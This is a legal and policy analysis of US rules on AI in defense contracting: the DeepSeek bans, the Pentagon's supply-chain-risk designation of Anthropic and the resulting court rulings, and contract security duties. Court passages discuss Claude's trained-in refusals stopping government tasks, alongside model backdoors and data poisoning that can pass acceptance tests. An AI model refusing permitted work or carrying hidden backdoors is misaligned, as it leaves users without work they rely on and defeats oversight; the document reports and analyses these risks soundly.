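"Covered artificial intelligence" means "any artificial intelligence, or successor artificial intelligence, developed by the Chinese company DeepSeek". It also includes AI from High Flyer, the hedge fund that owns DeepSeek, and from any entity that High Flyer owns, funds or supports. The secretary had 30 days, until 17 January 2026, to require the removal of covered AI from the department's systems and devices. By the same date, contractors had to stop using it "with respect to the performance of a contract" with the department.

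The definition also covers any entity in which High Flyer directly or indirectly has a stake of at least 20 percent. If High Flyer owned half of one company, and that company owned 40 percent of an AI startup, multiplying the shares would give an indirect stake of exactly 20 percent. The act doesn't specify this method, and a contractor may have no way of finding out the ownership shares. The definition sets no minimum for funding or support, so even a small grant might count.

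A "covered artificial intelligence company" belongs to a much wider group. It is any provider of AI models or applications that meets at least one of these conditions:

- It has its domicile in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea.
- One of those countries owns, controls or influences it, without safeguards that satisfy the Pentagon.
- It appears on the Consolidated Screening List, which combines US export and sanctions blacklists.
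- It appears on the 1260H list of companies that the Pentagon links to the Chinese military.

The secretary had to consider, within the same 30 days, whether to issue guidance excluding AI from any of these companies that posed a risk to national security. Contractors have to stop using that AI only if the secretary issues the guidance.

Freshfields' *AI Supply Chain and Security* (2026) nevertheless puts both groups under the heading "Covered AI". WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* (2025) describes an outright ban on AI from the four countries, for contractors as well as the Pentagon. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* summarises the section almost as broadly. These readings are hard to reconcile with the enacted text. If every Chinese company's AI were already banned,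 Congress would have had no reason to require the secretary to consider banning it, and courts usually avoid interpretations that make part of a law pointless.

This matters because the strongest open-weight models now come from Chinese companies other than DeepSeek. On the narrower reading, a contractor may use GLM-5.3, Kimi K3 or Alibaba's Qwen until the secretary issues guidance. That guidance could certainly cover Alibaba. The company has sued the Pentagon, and a July 2026 court order temporarily shielded it from a rule about lobbyists. But the Pentagon's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 40* (2026), an instruction that changes procurement rules across the department, requires contracting officers to treat Alibaba as a Chinese military company for every other purpose.

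The secretary can waive the ban case by case for scientific research, for testing and analysis, for counterterrorism and other operations, or for "mission critical functions", which could cover a great deal. The secretary must take whatever steps seem necessary to reduce the risk, but section 1532 sets no time limit on a waiver and doesn't require a report to Congress.

Section 6604 of the same act gave the Director of National Intelligence 60 days to write standards for removing "the DeepSeek application or any successor application or service" from intelligence agencies' national security systems, including those that contractors run for them. AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 6604* shows that the standards must allow exceptions for research and national security. DeepSeek's website and phone app clearly qualify as an application, but a lawyer could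 argue that a file of model weights alone does not. That argument would be of little use at the NSA or NGA, which must also follow section 1532 because they belong to the Defense Department.

### What the Huawei ban taught

Congress had used the same approach against Chinese telecoms equipment. Section 889 of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2019 named Huawei, ZTE and three other companies. The law firm Freshfields and the legal research group LawAI both compare the DeepSeek ban to Section 889, but the two laws differ in ways that matter to contractors.

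| | Section 889, telecoms | Section 1532, AI |
|---|---|---|
| Parts inside another company's product | Covered if they are a substantial or essential component, or critical technology | No rule on components |
| A contractor's use outside its government work | Covered | Not covered |
| Time to comply | One year for government purchases, two for contractors' own use | 30 days |
| Contract clause | In solicitations, with a statement from each bidder | None made public |
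| Subcontractors | The prime contractor must pass most of the clause down | No explicit rule |

The Pentagon enforces its telecoms bans mainly through paperwork. Each bidder must state whether it supplies the banned equipment at all. If it does, it must also state whether it will supply any under this contract and, if so, give details. The contracting officer passes those details to the office that wants the product and cannot award the contract unless someone has granted a waiver. A contractor that discovers banned equipment later reports it through a Pentagon website. For nuclear and homeland defence missions, the secretary can waive the ban only once, for one year, after certifying to Congress that the department is reducing the risk and removing the equipment. Section 1532 has no comparable requirements.

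The contracting officer may accept a bidder's "no" unless there is an independent reason to doubt it, so the system relies on what suppliers know about their own products. This was already a problem with security cameras, because Chinese manufacturers often made cameras that other companies sold under their own brands. Buyers could at least open a camera and inspect the parts. Similarly, tests can check a model's weights for signs that it was derived from another model, but neither the buyer nor the supplier has to run them.

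Freshfields expects contractors and suppliers further down the chain to have to certify that they comply with the AI ban. It also expects these certifications to lead to False Claims Act cases and become an issue in mergers. A defence company that bought an AI startup could be held responsible for a fine-tuned model whose makers had never recorded where it came from.

### A ban without a contract clause

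As of late 2026, there is no public sign that the Pentagon has issued a memo or procurement rule to carry out section 1532, though it may have ordered the removal internally. The July class deviation has a new part on prohibited sources, but its covering memo does not list section 1532 among the measures it implements.

Congress wrote the contractor ban directly into law, so it applies even without a contract clause. But contractors have no official guidance on how hard they must look for DeepSeek's models or whom to tell if they find one. It is also uncertain whether the ban binds subcontractors. The text refers to a contractor "under a contract with the Department of Defense", and the firm that labelled the drone footage has a contract only with the prime contractor. The missing clause also makes false claims cases harder, because government lawyers would have to argue that a request for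 payment implied compliance with a law that the contract never mentioned.

Any rule that is eventually issued may clarify little. The Pentagon several times postponed a formal rulemaking for its ban on contractors whose lobbyists also represent Chinese military companies, then issued a class deviation instead. Covington's *Regulations Issued for New Restrictions on Defense Contractors Retaining Outside Consultants* (2026) found that the deviation added few details to the statute's text.

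A proposed rule on semiconductors would be a better template. According to Inside Government Contracts' *FAR Council Issues Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026), prime contractors would have to impose the ban on every subcontractor that supplies electronics. A company that disclosed a banned chip in a product it didn't make would be protected from civil liability related to the disclosure. AI contractors need this protection even more, because they often don't know a model's full ancestry. Without it, a prime contractor that learns its supplier's model came from DeepSeek has good reason not to disclose it.

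Other Pentagon rules don't fill the gap. A rule in effect since 30 June 2026 bars the department from awarding new contracts to Chinese military companies that operate in the United States, but it exempts components. It would presumably stop a purchase from Alibaba itself, but probably not one from an American firm whose product contains Qwen.

Early in 2026, the General Services Administration (GSA), which runs purchasing contracts for the whole government, proposed a contract clause that called for American AI systems rather than banning those from adversary states. Subject to Inquiry's *GSA AI Procurement Rules Would Introduce New Disclosure and Use Rights Requirements* (2026) reported that the clause would go into all solicitations and contracts for AI capabilities, and would also govern data rights, disclosure and security. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will,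 2026) reported that by 1 October GSA had issued a version for immediate use, ahead of formal rulemaking, that incorporated some public comments. Contractors should therefore work from the October text and not the draft. Any requirement for American AI also has to address models derived from foreign ones, since a company in Ohio that fine-tunes Qwen, a Chinese model, may sincerely call the result American.

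### The wider ban for civilian agencies

Civilian agencies are now under a broader ban on DeepSeek than the Pentagon is. The civilian ban is based on a 2018 law that created an interagency council to review evidence about risky suppliers. When the council recommends excluding a supplier, the Department of Homeland Security, the Pentagon and the Director of National Intelligence can each issue an order for their own part of the government, according to Inside Government Contracts' *First Order Issued Under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act* (2025).

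DHS published its order against DeepSeek on 20 October 2026. Civilian agencies must stop buying DeepSeek's products and remove those they have, along with "third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations". The order does not apply to national security systems. Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026) gives the order's original release date as 24 July, while Johnson (2026), in *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies*, dates the secretary's letter to 26 June. Agencies had 60 days from the order's issuance to request an exception. If that period began on either date, it ended before DHS published the order.

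The stated reasons mostly concern the personal data that DeepSeek's online service sends to China. Johnson points out that some of these privacy concerns could also apply to American models. The order also warns that the models "may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities". That is a weaker basis for removing products that run DeepSeek's weights on American computers, which may be the hardest to find. *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems* (Udinmwen, 2026) called third-party implementations a major tracking challenge.

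The order does not stop private companies or individuals from using DeepSeek, according to The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026). South Korea had already restricted DeepSeek on government computers in February 2025.

The National Law Review notes that solicitations and contracts issued after 4 December 2023 must include clauses on such exclusion orders. If the defense secretary issued a matching order, it could apply to contractors under terms many of them have already accepted.

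### Four cases

The four cases below assume that the armoured-vehicle detector is for the US Army, and all involve a DeepSeek model. If the model came from Alibaba or Moonshot instead, section 1532 would allow all four until the secretary issued guidance.

If an engineer at the contractor pastes some of the detector's code into DeepSeek's website to get help with a bug, this breaks the law, because the engineer is using DeepSeek's AI to perform the contract. There is no exception for small tasks. The engineer may still use the site at home to plan a holiday. The TikTok ban is stricter in this respect. As DHS describes it, the app may not even be present on the contractor's information technology that the ban covers. Section 1532 lets a contractor keep DeepSeek for unrelated commercial work, although blocking the site for everyone is easier than checking what each person uses it for. It is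 less clear whether the company is responsible if the engineer ignored company rules.

A contractor that runs DeepSeek's weights on a computer with no internet connection still breaks the ban, even though no data can reach China, because the ban covers AI that DeepSeek developed wherever it runs. Renting the same model from an American cloud provider would also break it. Researchers under a Pentagon contract would need a waiver to study the model's weaknesses by attacking it, and the act allows waivers for testing.

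The ban's application is less clear when an American company fine-tunes DeepSeek's weights and sells the result under its own name. In 2025, for example, the American company Perplexity released R1 1776, a version of DeepSeek-R1 that it had trained further to remove Chinese censorship. One argument for allowing such a model is that Perplexity, not DeepSeek, developed it. The phrase "successor artificial intelligence" may not defeat this argument, because the words "developed by" appear to apply to successors too. Freshfields warns that the phrase raises complex questions about how far the ban extends.

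The argument that the ban covers the fine-tuned model seems stronger. Fine-tuning leaves most of the original weights nearly unchanged, so anyone who runs the new model is also running AI that DeepSeek developed. The opposing side could reply that Congress covered components when it legislated on telecoms equipment but left them out here. Until a court or the Pentagon decides, a contractor would be unwise to rely on that argument. The civilian order is much clearer, because a model fine-tuned from DeepSeek's weights is plainly a third-party product that uses them.

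A technical test of a model's descent won't always match the legal answer. For example, DeepSeek trained some Llama models on answers from R1. A test would trace those models to an American parent model, but the ban very probably covers them because DeepSeek did the later training.

In the last case, an American company trains its own model partly on text generated by DeepSeek's model. The finished model contains none of DeepSeek's weights, and section 1532 has no rule about training data, so the contractor can probably use it. But if the contractor ran DeepSeek's model to produce training examples for the detector's manual-reading assistant, that step used covered AI on the contract, even if the assistant is lawful.

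The civilian order is harder to apply here. A product trained on DeepSeek's answers was arguably "developed using" DeepSeek, and so was one whose programmers asked it for help with a few lines of code. If the order is read that broadly, it would be almost impossible to obey, because DeepSeek's answers are scattered across the web pages that every large developer copies. Applying that reading consistently would also make DeepSeek's own models count, oddly, as partly American if they copied American ones, as US agencies allege.

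### Banning by origin or by risk

The best argument for banning a developer by name is that the ban takes little expertise to enforce. A contracting officer can recognise the name DeepSeek but cannot judge a backdoor scan, and a clean scan would prove little. Congress also acted faster than the officials who weigh evidence about each supplier. It banned DeepSeek from Pentagon work about 11 months after the release of R1, whereas the civilian order came roughly a year and a half after the release. The first exclusion under the 2018 law behind that order came in September 2025, when the intelligence director's office published one against the software company Acronis AG.

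A ban based on a short list of names goes out of date quickly. DeepSeek was the obvious Chinese developer to ban in 2025, but by late 2026 it had several strong rivals that section 1532 does not automatically exclude. Chinese law gives Beijing much the same power over all of them. The ban also does not cover American models trained on poisoned data, and a contractor may wrongly take a supplier's "no DeepSeek" certificate as evidence that a model is safe.

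A more practical weakness is that models derived from DeepSeek can be renamed, and a supplier may hide a model's origin or not know it. This is more a reason to improve enforcement than to abandon the ban. If every contractor had to name its base model and require its suppliers to do the same, the Pentagon could check a sample of the disclosures against the models' weights.

Critics also worry that bans discourage research on the models that most need studying, though there is little evidence of this. The Department of Energy let two of its national laboratories study DeepSeek even though it had barred general use, according to FedScoop's *Department of Energy national labs study DeepSeek*. A large laboratory can arrange such permission more easily than a small university team, which might choose another model to avoid the paperwork. A standing waiver for tests on isolated computers would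 remove most of the problem at little risk.

Judging each model by its risk requires more than test scores; it also means weighing the developer's origin against the model's intended use. The secretary's unused power over other covered companies would probably allow this. Guidance could bar all Chinese developers' models from processing enemy material, writing software or helping choose targets, but permit some of them for low-stakes work.

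Section 1532 does not define a derived model, so the guidance would need to define the term to be enforceable. A sensible definition would include any model whose training started from an excluded developer's weights, since a buyer can often check that. It would leave out models that merely learned from the developer's published answers, because almost no supplier could truthfully certify that its training data contained none of them.

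## Excluding a domestic supplier: the Anthropic designation

The DeepSeek bans are based on the developer's ties to a foreign state, but in March 2026 the Pentagon excluded an American developer, Anthropic, by designating it a supply-chain risk. The department did not claim to have found tampering in Claude, Anthropic's family of language models. The dispute was over contract terms that prohibited using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare. A federal appeals court upheld the exclusion in September, and Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case.

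### Two powers to exclude a supplier

The Pentagon relied on two laws. Section 3252 of title 10 comes from the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2011, when Congress feared that a globalized technology industry left military networks open to attack. Section 4713 of title 41 is part of the 2018 law used for the civilian order against DeepSeek, but it lets the head of a single agency act for that agency. The table draws on the rulings in Anthropic's two lawsuits, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) and the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026).

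| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The defense secretary | The head of the agency |
| The risk | "An adversary" may sabotage, maliciously add functions to or otherwise subvert a system | "Any person" may sabotage a product, maliciously add functions, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it |
| What the government can exclude | The supplier's products from national security systems, including those that contractors provide | The supplier from the agency's contracts, and from subcontracts for the agency's work |
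| Written findings | Exclusion is necessary to protect national security, and no less intrusive measure is reasonably available | The same |
| Checks | Consultation with procurement officials, a risk assessment, and an explanation to Congress of the alternatives considered | Notice to the supplier and a chance to respond, which the agency can delay in an urgent case |
| Court review | A federal trial court heard Anthropic's challenge | Only the D.C. Circuit, within 60 days of notice |

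Agencies had rarely used section 4713, according to the Yale law blog Notice & Comment. Neither law stops a contractor from using the supplier's products in unrelated commercial work.

### From negotiation to designation

US intelligence and defense agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic received a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 the CDAO signed an agreement worth up to $200 million with the company. Throughout that time, the terms for military users included the two prohibitions.

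In autumn 2025, during discussions about putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department told Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. It argued that Claude could not yet carry out lethal attacks reliably by itself, and that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he said, he would either exclude it as a supply-chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act, treating Claude as essential to national security and compelling Anthropic to supply it without the restrictions.

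Anthropic refused, and on 27 February President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its technology, giving the Pentagon six months to phase it out (O'Brien and Toropin, 2026, *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic technology*). About an hour later Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Government lawyers later conceded that no law authorised an order that broad.

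Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. The analysis behind it was a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, who was also negotiating the contract. Pentagon rules assign that risk assessment to the under secretary for intelligence. On 4 March, Michael wrote "I think we are very close here" in an email to Anthropic about a new contract.

### Deadlines, reversals and rulings

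On 5 March the department's chief information officer told its components to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days and to write the restriction into all current and future contracts. Four days later Anthropic sued to challenge the designations under both laws. Judge Rita Lin in California blocked the section 3252 designation and the orders from Trump and Hegseth on 26 March, but on 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the section 4713 designation. MeriTalk reported that contractors therefore still could not use Claude on defense contracts but could use it for other customers.

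In mid-July the Air Force told many of the largest military contractors to remove any Anthropic products from all the software they used for weapons and control systems by 1 September, or risk losing all their Pentagon business. Within a month they heard that they could disregard the instruction for now. This account comes from *U.S. military wants AI dominance. Feuds and China may thwart it* (2026), an article ChinaTechNews reposted, apparently from The New York Times. The article gives no reason for the reversal. The deadline fell exactly 180 days after the March memo, but Lin had blocked that memo, so the Air Force may have been relying on the section 4713 designation instead.

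The same article reports that the NSA kept using Mythos, a powerful Anthropic model, to find weaknesses in the Pentagon's own systems. Officials were also testing whether it could break into well-protected foreign networks. One recently departed official said that giving up Mythos would have been "unilateral disarmament".

Lin ruled for Anthropic on almost all its claims on 27 August. She found that section 3252 is aimed at covert acts by an adversary, that Hegseth had skipped required steps, and that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. The department kept moving its work elsewhere. On 10 September, Michael told Vincent and other reporters that about 90 percent of the classified work had moved, and that Maven's had moved months earlier. The department thus took more than six months to remove one supplier from systems it controlled, though Lin's orders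 meant it did not have to hurry.

On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the section 4713 designation by two votes to one. Anthropic asked the full court for a rehearing on 13 October. A week later 17 former officials, including former national security advisers Susan Rice and Jake Sullivan, filed a brief supporting the request. They argued that the designation was a pretext, because the government announced the penalty before preparing any formal justification. They also warned that the ruling would "threaten all defense contractors" (Vincent, 2026, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider*).

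The exclusion remains in force while the litigation continues. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing in mid-November. On 20 November, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

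### Operational risk or contract dispute

The government's best argument is that a supplier's power to withhold or alter critical technology can endanger operations even if the supplier intends no sabotage. The America First Policy Institute (AFPI) made this argument in a brief for the government. If the headquarters assistant refused to process a list of targets in the middle of an operation, the soldiers would lose a tool they had planned around, whether the supplier meant to harm them or was acting on principle.

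Judge Gregory Katsas and the majority accepted this view. They noted that Claude's built-in restrictions had stopped it from performing tasks for government users more than once. A dispute had also arisen over whether the contract allowed its use in an ongoing overseas operation. Section 4713 covers "any person", and the majority took "deny" to mean simply declining to allow something, so Anthropic's reasons did not matter. *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (Reuters, 2026) quotes Katsas on "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing operations to fail.

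Anthropic's best argument is that Congress wrote these laws to stop spies and saboteurs. In section 4713, "otherwise manipulate" ends a list that begins with sabotage and malicious functions, which suggests that Congress had similar acts in mind. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson concluded in dissent that the law covers "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means". Anthropic had stated its restrictions openly, and the department had worked under them for two years. *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) also criticised the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's words pointed to different threats.

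Henderson warned that, under the majority's reading, a contractor becomes a supply-chain risk if it is willing and able to enforce a restriction the department considers unreasonable. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) argues that this threatens ordinary licence terms. CCIA is a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court, but the concern is reasonable because many commercial licences limit how customers may use a product.

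The two incidents that the majority cited look less serious in Lin's ruling. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had been using the commercial version of Claude, which refused some prompts, and Anthropic worked to fix the problem. In the overseas operation, an Anthropic executive raised questions with another vendor about a use of Claude but took no further action, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, later confirmed that the company had no objection. But Michael declared that Anthropic had told the department to call in real time if it needed an exception to one of the prohibitions, an arrangement to which a commander could reasonably object.

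The department could have dealt with the problem by buying from another supplier, and Anthropic had offered to help with the move. But a designation also reaches subcontractors, which ending a contract does not. Lin pointed out that ordinary rules already restrict subcontracts with suppliers the government has barred. Those rules exempt commercial off-the-shelf products, however, which may include Claude in many contractors' tools, so the government has a point about subcontractors, though Michael did not make it in his memo.

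The two rulings are partly compatible, because Lin applied a law about an "adversary" and Katsas applied one about "any person". They conflict directly on motive and procedure. Lin found that the government was punishing speech, while the majority found that it was responding to the refusal of an essential contract term. Lin also held that Anthropic should have had notice before the exclusion, but the majority was satisfied with prompt notice and a fair chance to contest the exclusion.

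### How much control the supplier had

Michael warned in his memo that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of a military operation. Anthropic presented evidence, which the government did not rebut in Lin's court, that it only delivers the model and cannot alter it, shut it down or see the prompts once the model is running on the department's systems. The government then shifted its argument to the risk that Anthropic might poison a future version.

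The department and its cloud providers test each new version before installing it, and Lin saw no evidence that these tests were inadequate. This is the weakest part of her reasoning technically, because a model with a backdoor can pass an acceptance test, but the same is true of models from Anthropic's competitors. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Judge Neomi Rao called the model "a fundamental black box" at the hearing in May. The government conceded in California that Claude was no riskier than any other such model. Its case for singling out Anthropic therefore depends on the claim that Anthropic is more likely than other suppliers to plant something harmful, and the contract dispute is weak evidence for that.

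Refusals that a developer trains into a model are a more realistic problem. They stay in the weights after delivery and take effect without any action by the supplier. Even if a contract permits all lawful uses, so that the supplier cannot object to one, the model can still refuse. The department would also need to test any replacement model for refusals, using the tasks it expects soldiers to give the model.

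### Finding one model in a contractor's work

Hegseth's announcement and the designation caused confusion well beyond the Pentagon's networks. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic, worried about the consequences. One partner switched to a competing model for a non-defense contract with the Food and Drug Administration. Trade associations told Lin's court that their members had "no clear guidance" on products that contained work done with Anthropic's help.

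The armoured-vehicle detector shows why the search is difficult. The detector contains no language model, but Claude could have been used in several ways to make it.

| Where Claude might be | How the contractor could look | Record that would help |
|---|---|---|
| The contractor's own accounts with Anthropic | Check invoices, access keys and network logs | A list of keys and the contract each one serves |
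| A cloud service that offers many models | Check which models each project has used | Usage logs with the model's name, version and date |
| A feature of another company's software | Ask the vendor, because network logs may show only the vendor's address | A list of models from the vendor, with notice of each change |
| The labelling subcontractor's tools | Ask the subcontractor, which must ask its own suppliers | The same list from every company in the chain |
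| Code or documents that Claude helped write | Usually impossible from the finished text | A note, made at the time, of which model helped with which file |

The hardest question is how the ban applies to code written with Claude's help. A contractor can cancel a coding assistant in a day, but rewriting all the code it helped write could take months, and the finished code has no connection to Anthropic. The blogger thezvi warned in *Anthropic Officially, Arbitrarily and Capriciously Designated a Supply Chain Risk* that the ban could stop large software vendors from using Claude even to maintain code they sell to the military. The Pentagon's rules under section 3252 cover tools that a contractor uses "to a significant extent" in the work and exclude equipment it acquires incidentally, so a coding assistant used only occasionally might fall outside them. The March memo applied the prohibition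 to all defense contracts without resolving the question.

Supplier certificates would not have settled the matter either. If a contractor asks 60 suppliers whether they use Claude, and each has a 98 percent chance of answering correctly, the chance that all 60 are right is 0.98^60, or about 30 percent.

An AI bill of materials for the detector would answer part of the question if it listed the models that helped make the product as well as those inside it. The entries need dates, because a software vendor can switch models without telling its customers. They should also identify the contract each model was used for, so that a company can remove a model from its Pentagon work and keep using it elsewhere, as the law allows.

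### Relying on one model

Vincent reported that Claude was the first frontier model on highly restricted classified networks. Michael has since said that the Pentagon made a mistake by being "solely reliant on one model", whatever the merits of its dispute with Anthropic. A sole supplier could also go bankrupt, fall behind its competitors or suffer a security breach. The department now uses several suppliers. Michael said that Maven's users prefer the newer ChatGPT to Claude and find Grok faster than both. He gave no measurements, however, and he has a stake in the move looking successful.

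Having several suppliers helps only if the department can switch between them safely. A Pentagon official boasted that the department had integrated a version of Gemini within four days of its commercial release, which left little time to test for refusals, errors or hidden behaviour. For the headquarters assistant, the army should keep its prompts, test questions and past results in a form that works with any model, and run the tests on the reserve model whenever either model changes. Otherwise it could discover that the reserve model cannot do the job only after losing its main supplier.

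## Security duties written into defense contracts

Bans and designations determine who may supply AI to the Pentagon, but suppliers' duties to protect their data and models depend mostly on their contracts. Three sections of the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2026 are meant to strengthen those contracts, but all three are instructions to the defense secretary. A supplier has a new duty only after the department writes the rule and a contracting officer puts it in the supplier's contract.

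### What Congress ordered

*FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (AGORA, 2025) requires a security policy for all the department's AI. The policy must address model tampering, attacks hidden in model files, jailbreaks and supply-chain attacks. The secretary also had to review current practice and report to Congress on the gaps, including the risks from unauthorised AI and from models made in "foreign countries of concern".

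Section 1513 matters most to suppliers. It requires a framework of security standards for the AI the department buys, covering insider threats, data poisoning, tampering and theft. The secretary must then change the procurement rules to make contractors follow it. According to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), the framework protects a system's source code, its weights, the data used to develop it and the software used to test it. It would therefore cover the armoured-vehicle detector's weights and its 20,000 training frames, which a contractor could argue fall outside the Army's 2024 policy on software bills of materials.

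Section 1533 creates a team, led by the department's chief AI officer, to write a standard method for assessing models. The method must include requirements for documenting how developers made a model (AGORA, *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533*, 2025).

| Section | What the department must do | Deadline | Effect on suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1512 | Adopt an AI security policy | 16 June 2026 | Indirect, through later contracts |
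| 1512 | Report to Congress on current practice and gaps | 31 August 2026 | None |
| 1513 | Update Congress on progress | 16 June 2026 | None |
| 1513 | Write the framework and change the procurement rules | None | New contract duties |
| 1533 | Set up the assessment team | 1 June 2026 | None |
| 1533 | Finish the assessment method | 1 June 2027 | Documentation that buyers may demand |
| 1533 | Assess all major AI systems | 1 January 2028 | Requests for evidence about existing products |

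As of late 2026, there is no public sign that the department has issued the section 1512 policy, the section 1513 framework or a procurement rule based on them. It may have met some reporting deadlines privately, because the act does not require it to publish what it sends to Congress. The act sets no deadline for the framework and only requires that it contain a plan with its own timetable.

Section 1513 also requires the secretary to weigh the security benefits of any requirement against the drawbacks of slowing AI development. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, contrast this with Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's declaration that "speed wins" in his January 2026 AI strategy memo, and suspect that the department will favour speed. Courtney notes that the memo also created a monthly board that can waive requirements not set by statute. A programme under time pressure might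 ask that board to excuse it from parts of the framework.

The section 1533 assessments will miss some important systems. A "major" system must have at least 500 users a year in the department, so a vehicle detector used by 120 drone operators and analysts would not qualify, even if many strikes relied on it. Basumallik and colleagues point out that some of the most powerful systems may have very few users.

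Courtney cites a Pentagon testing manual that already creates one documentation duty. It requires the government's test data to be independent of the contractor's training data, and to confirm that, the army needs to know which frames the contractor used. The manual also describes "data cards" for recording a dataset's contents, but the services have no binding standard for filling them in.

### How a duty reaches the labelling firm

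If the department finishes the section 1513 framework, it would then amend the Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement (DFARS), which contains the standard clauses for Pentagon contracts, or take "other similar action". The new clause would go into the army's contract with the prime contractor, but it might not apply to subcontractors. Section 1513 does not mention them and covers companies that have their own agreement with the department.

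Enabled Intelligence would probably be covered for its Sequoia work, because it has a contract with NGA and labelling is part of developing a model. The firm that labelled the detector's frames has a contract only with the prime contractor. It would be covered only if the clause included a flow-down, which requires the prime contractor to impose the same terms on its subcontractors.

An older clause, DFARS 252.204-7012, already applies to firms like this one. It requires a company to protect sensitive but unclassified defense information on its computers and to report a cyber incident within 72 hours. The prime contractor must include the same clause in any subcontract that involves such information. In practice, compliance depends on the army marking the footage correctly, and contractors have complained that the department marks information inconsistently, according to SC Media's *Pentagon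 weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026). If the video arrives unmarked, the labelling firm may not realise that it has these duties.

The clause relies on a NIST standard, Special Publication 800-171, which has 110 security requirements. Some of them would help against a dishonest annotator, such as those that require the firm to screen people before giving them access and to keep logs that trace each action to one user. But the standard is meant to keep information confidential. It does not require a second person to label any of the frames or anyone to measure the labels' accuracy, so a firm could meet all 110 requirements and still deliver poisoned data. Section 1513 could address this, because it names data poisoning as a risk the framework must cover.

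The Pentagon had planned to have outside assessors check many of these firms under its Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), and contracts were due to start including this requirement on 10 November 2026. The Department of War's *Forging the Arsenal of Freedom* (2026) announced on 13 July that the department had suspended the requirement, although firms must still assess themselves and the government will assess a selected few. A companion memo told contracting officers to remove the outside assessments from solicitations and existing contracts, according to the legal blog Byte Back (2026).

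Congress wanted the section 1513 framework to extend existing programmes such as CMMC, so the suspension makes it harder to predict what the framework will look like. The underlying CMMC regulation remains in place, and the accounting firm BDO's *CMMC Phase II Rollout Suspension* warns that certification could return in much the same form. Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reports that a reform task force had outlined short- and medium-term changes by late October.

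Without outside assessors, enforcement depends largely on what firms say about themselves. Each year a company official must affirm that the firm still complies. *CMMC Updates*, from NCMBC, a North Carolina centre that helps businesses win military work, notes that this affirmation is a representation to the government.

The labelling firm might affirm that it can trace each action to an individual, although 12 annotators share a login. If the prime contractor then bills the army for the labels, the labelling firm could be liable even though the army never paid it directly, because the False Claims Act also applies to a company that knowingly causes someone else to submit a false claim.

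Freshfields describes a steady run of Justice Department settlements in 2025 with companies that had accepted security terms without doing the work to comply. National Law Review's *Artificial Intelligence in Defense Contracting* (2026) says that misrepresenting the origin or quality of training data could also lead to a case, and that a contractor might be liable for poisoned data that it could have discovered and did not disclose. But a firm that is genuinely unaware that an annotator is dishonest has made no false statement.

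### Controls the rules could draw on

Section 1513 requires the department to use existing security documents as far as possible. One obvious source is the AI data security guidance that the NSA, CISA, the FBI and agencies in Australia, New Zealand and Britain published in May 2025. The table applies the guidance's main controls to the labelling firm.

| Control | What the firm would do | What it could miss |
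|---|---|---|
| Track provenance in a signed log that nobody can rewrite | Record the source of each clip and the labeller of each frame | A false entry made at the start |
| Hash data in storage and in transit | Hash each batch on arrival and on delivery | Labels that were wrong before hashing |
| Digitally sign approved revisions | Have a named reviewer sign each set of labels | A dishonest reviewer |
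| Encrypt data and restrict access | Show annotators only the frames assigned to them | An authorised annotator who omits boxes |
| Look for anomalies before training | Compare the annotators' patterns of error | A few bad frames among many honest mistakes |
| Delete data securely | Wipe the footage when the job ends | What a trained model has already learned |

The guidance also recommends that developers of third-party models give assurances about their data sources and certify that the training data contained no known compromised data. A developer that had never checked for compromised data could honestly sign such a certificate, so a buyer should also ask what checks the developer made.

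The joint supply-chain guidance the NSA released in March 2026 adds controls for finished models, such as verifying their hashes and signatures and choosing file formats that cannot run code. More advice should follow, because section 6601 of the same act directs the NSA to write guidance on defending AI against theft and sabotage by foreign states, according to the Congressional Research Service.

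None of this guidance binds a supplier by itself. But the army's prime contractor could copy the controls in the table into its next labelling subcontract without waiting for a new DFARS clause, which would make them enforceable like any other term.

### Proposals to make suppliers report problems

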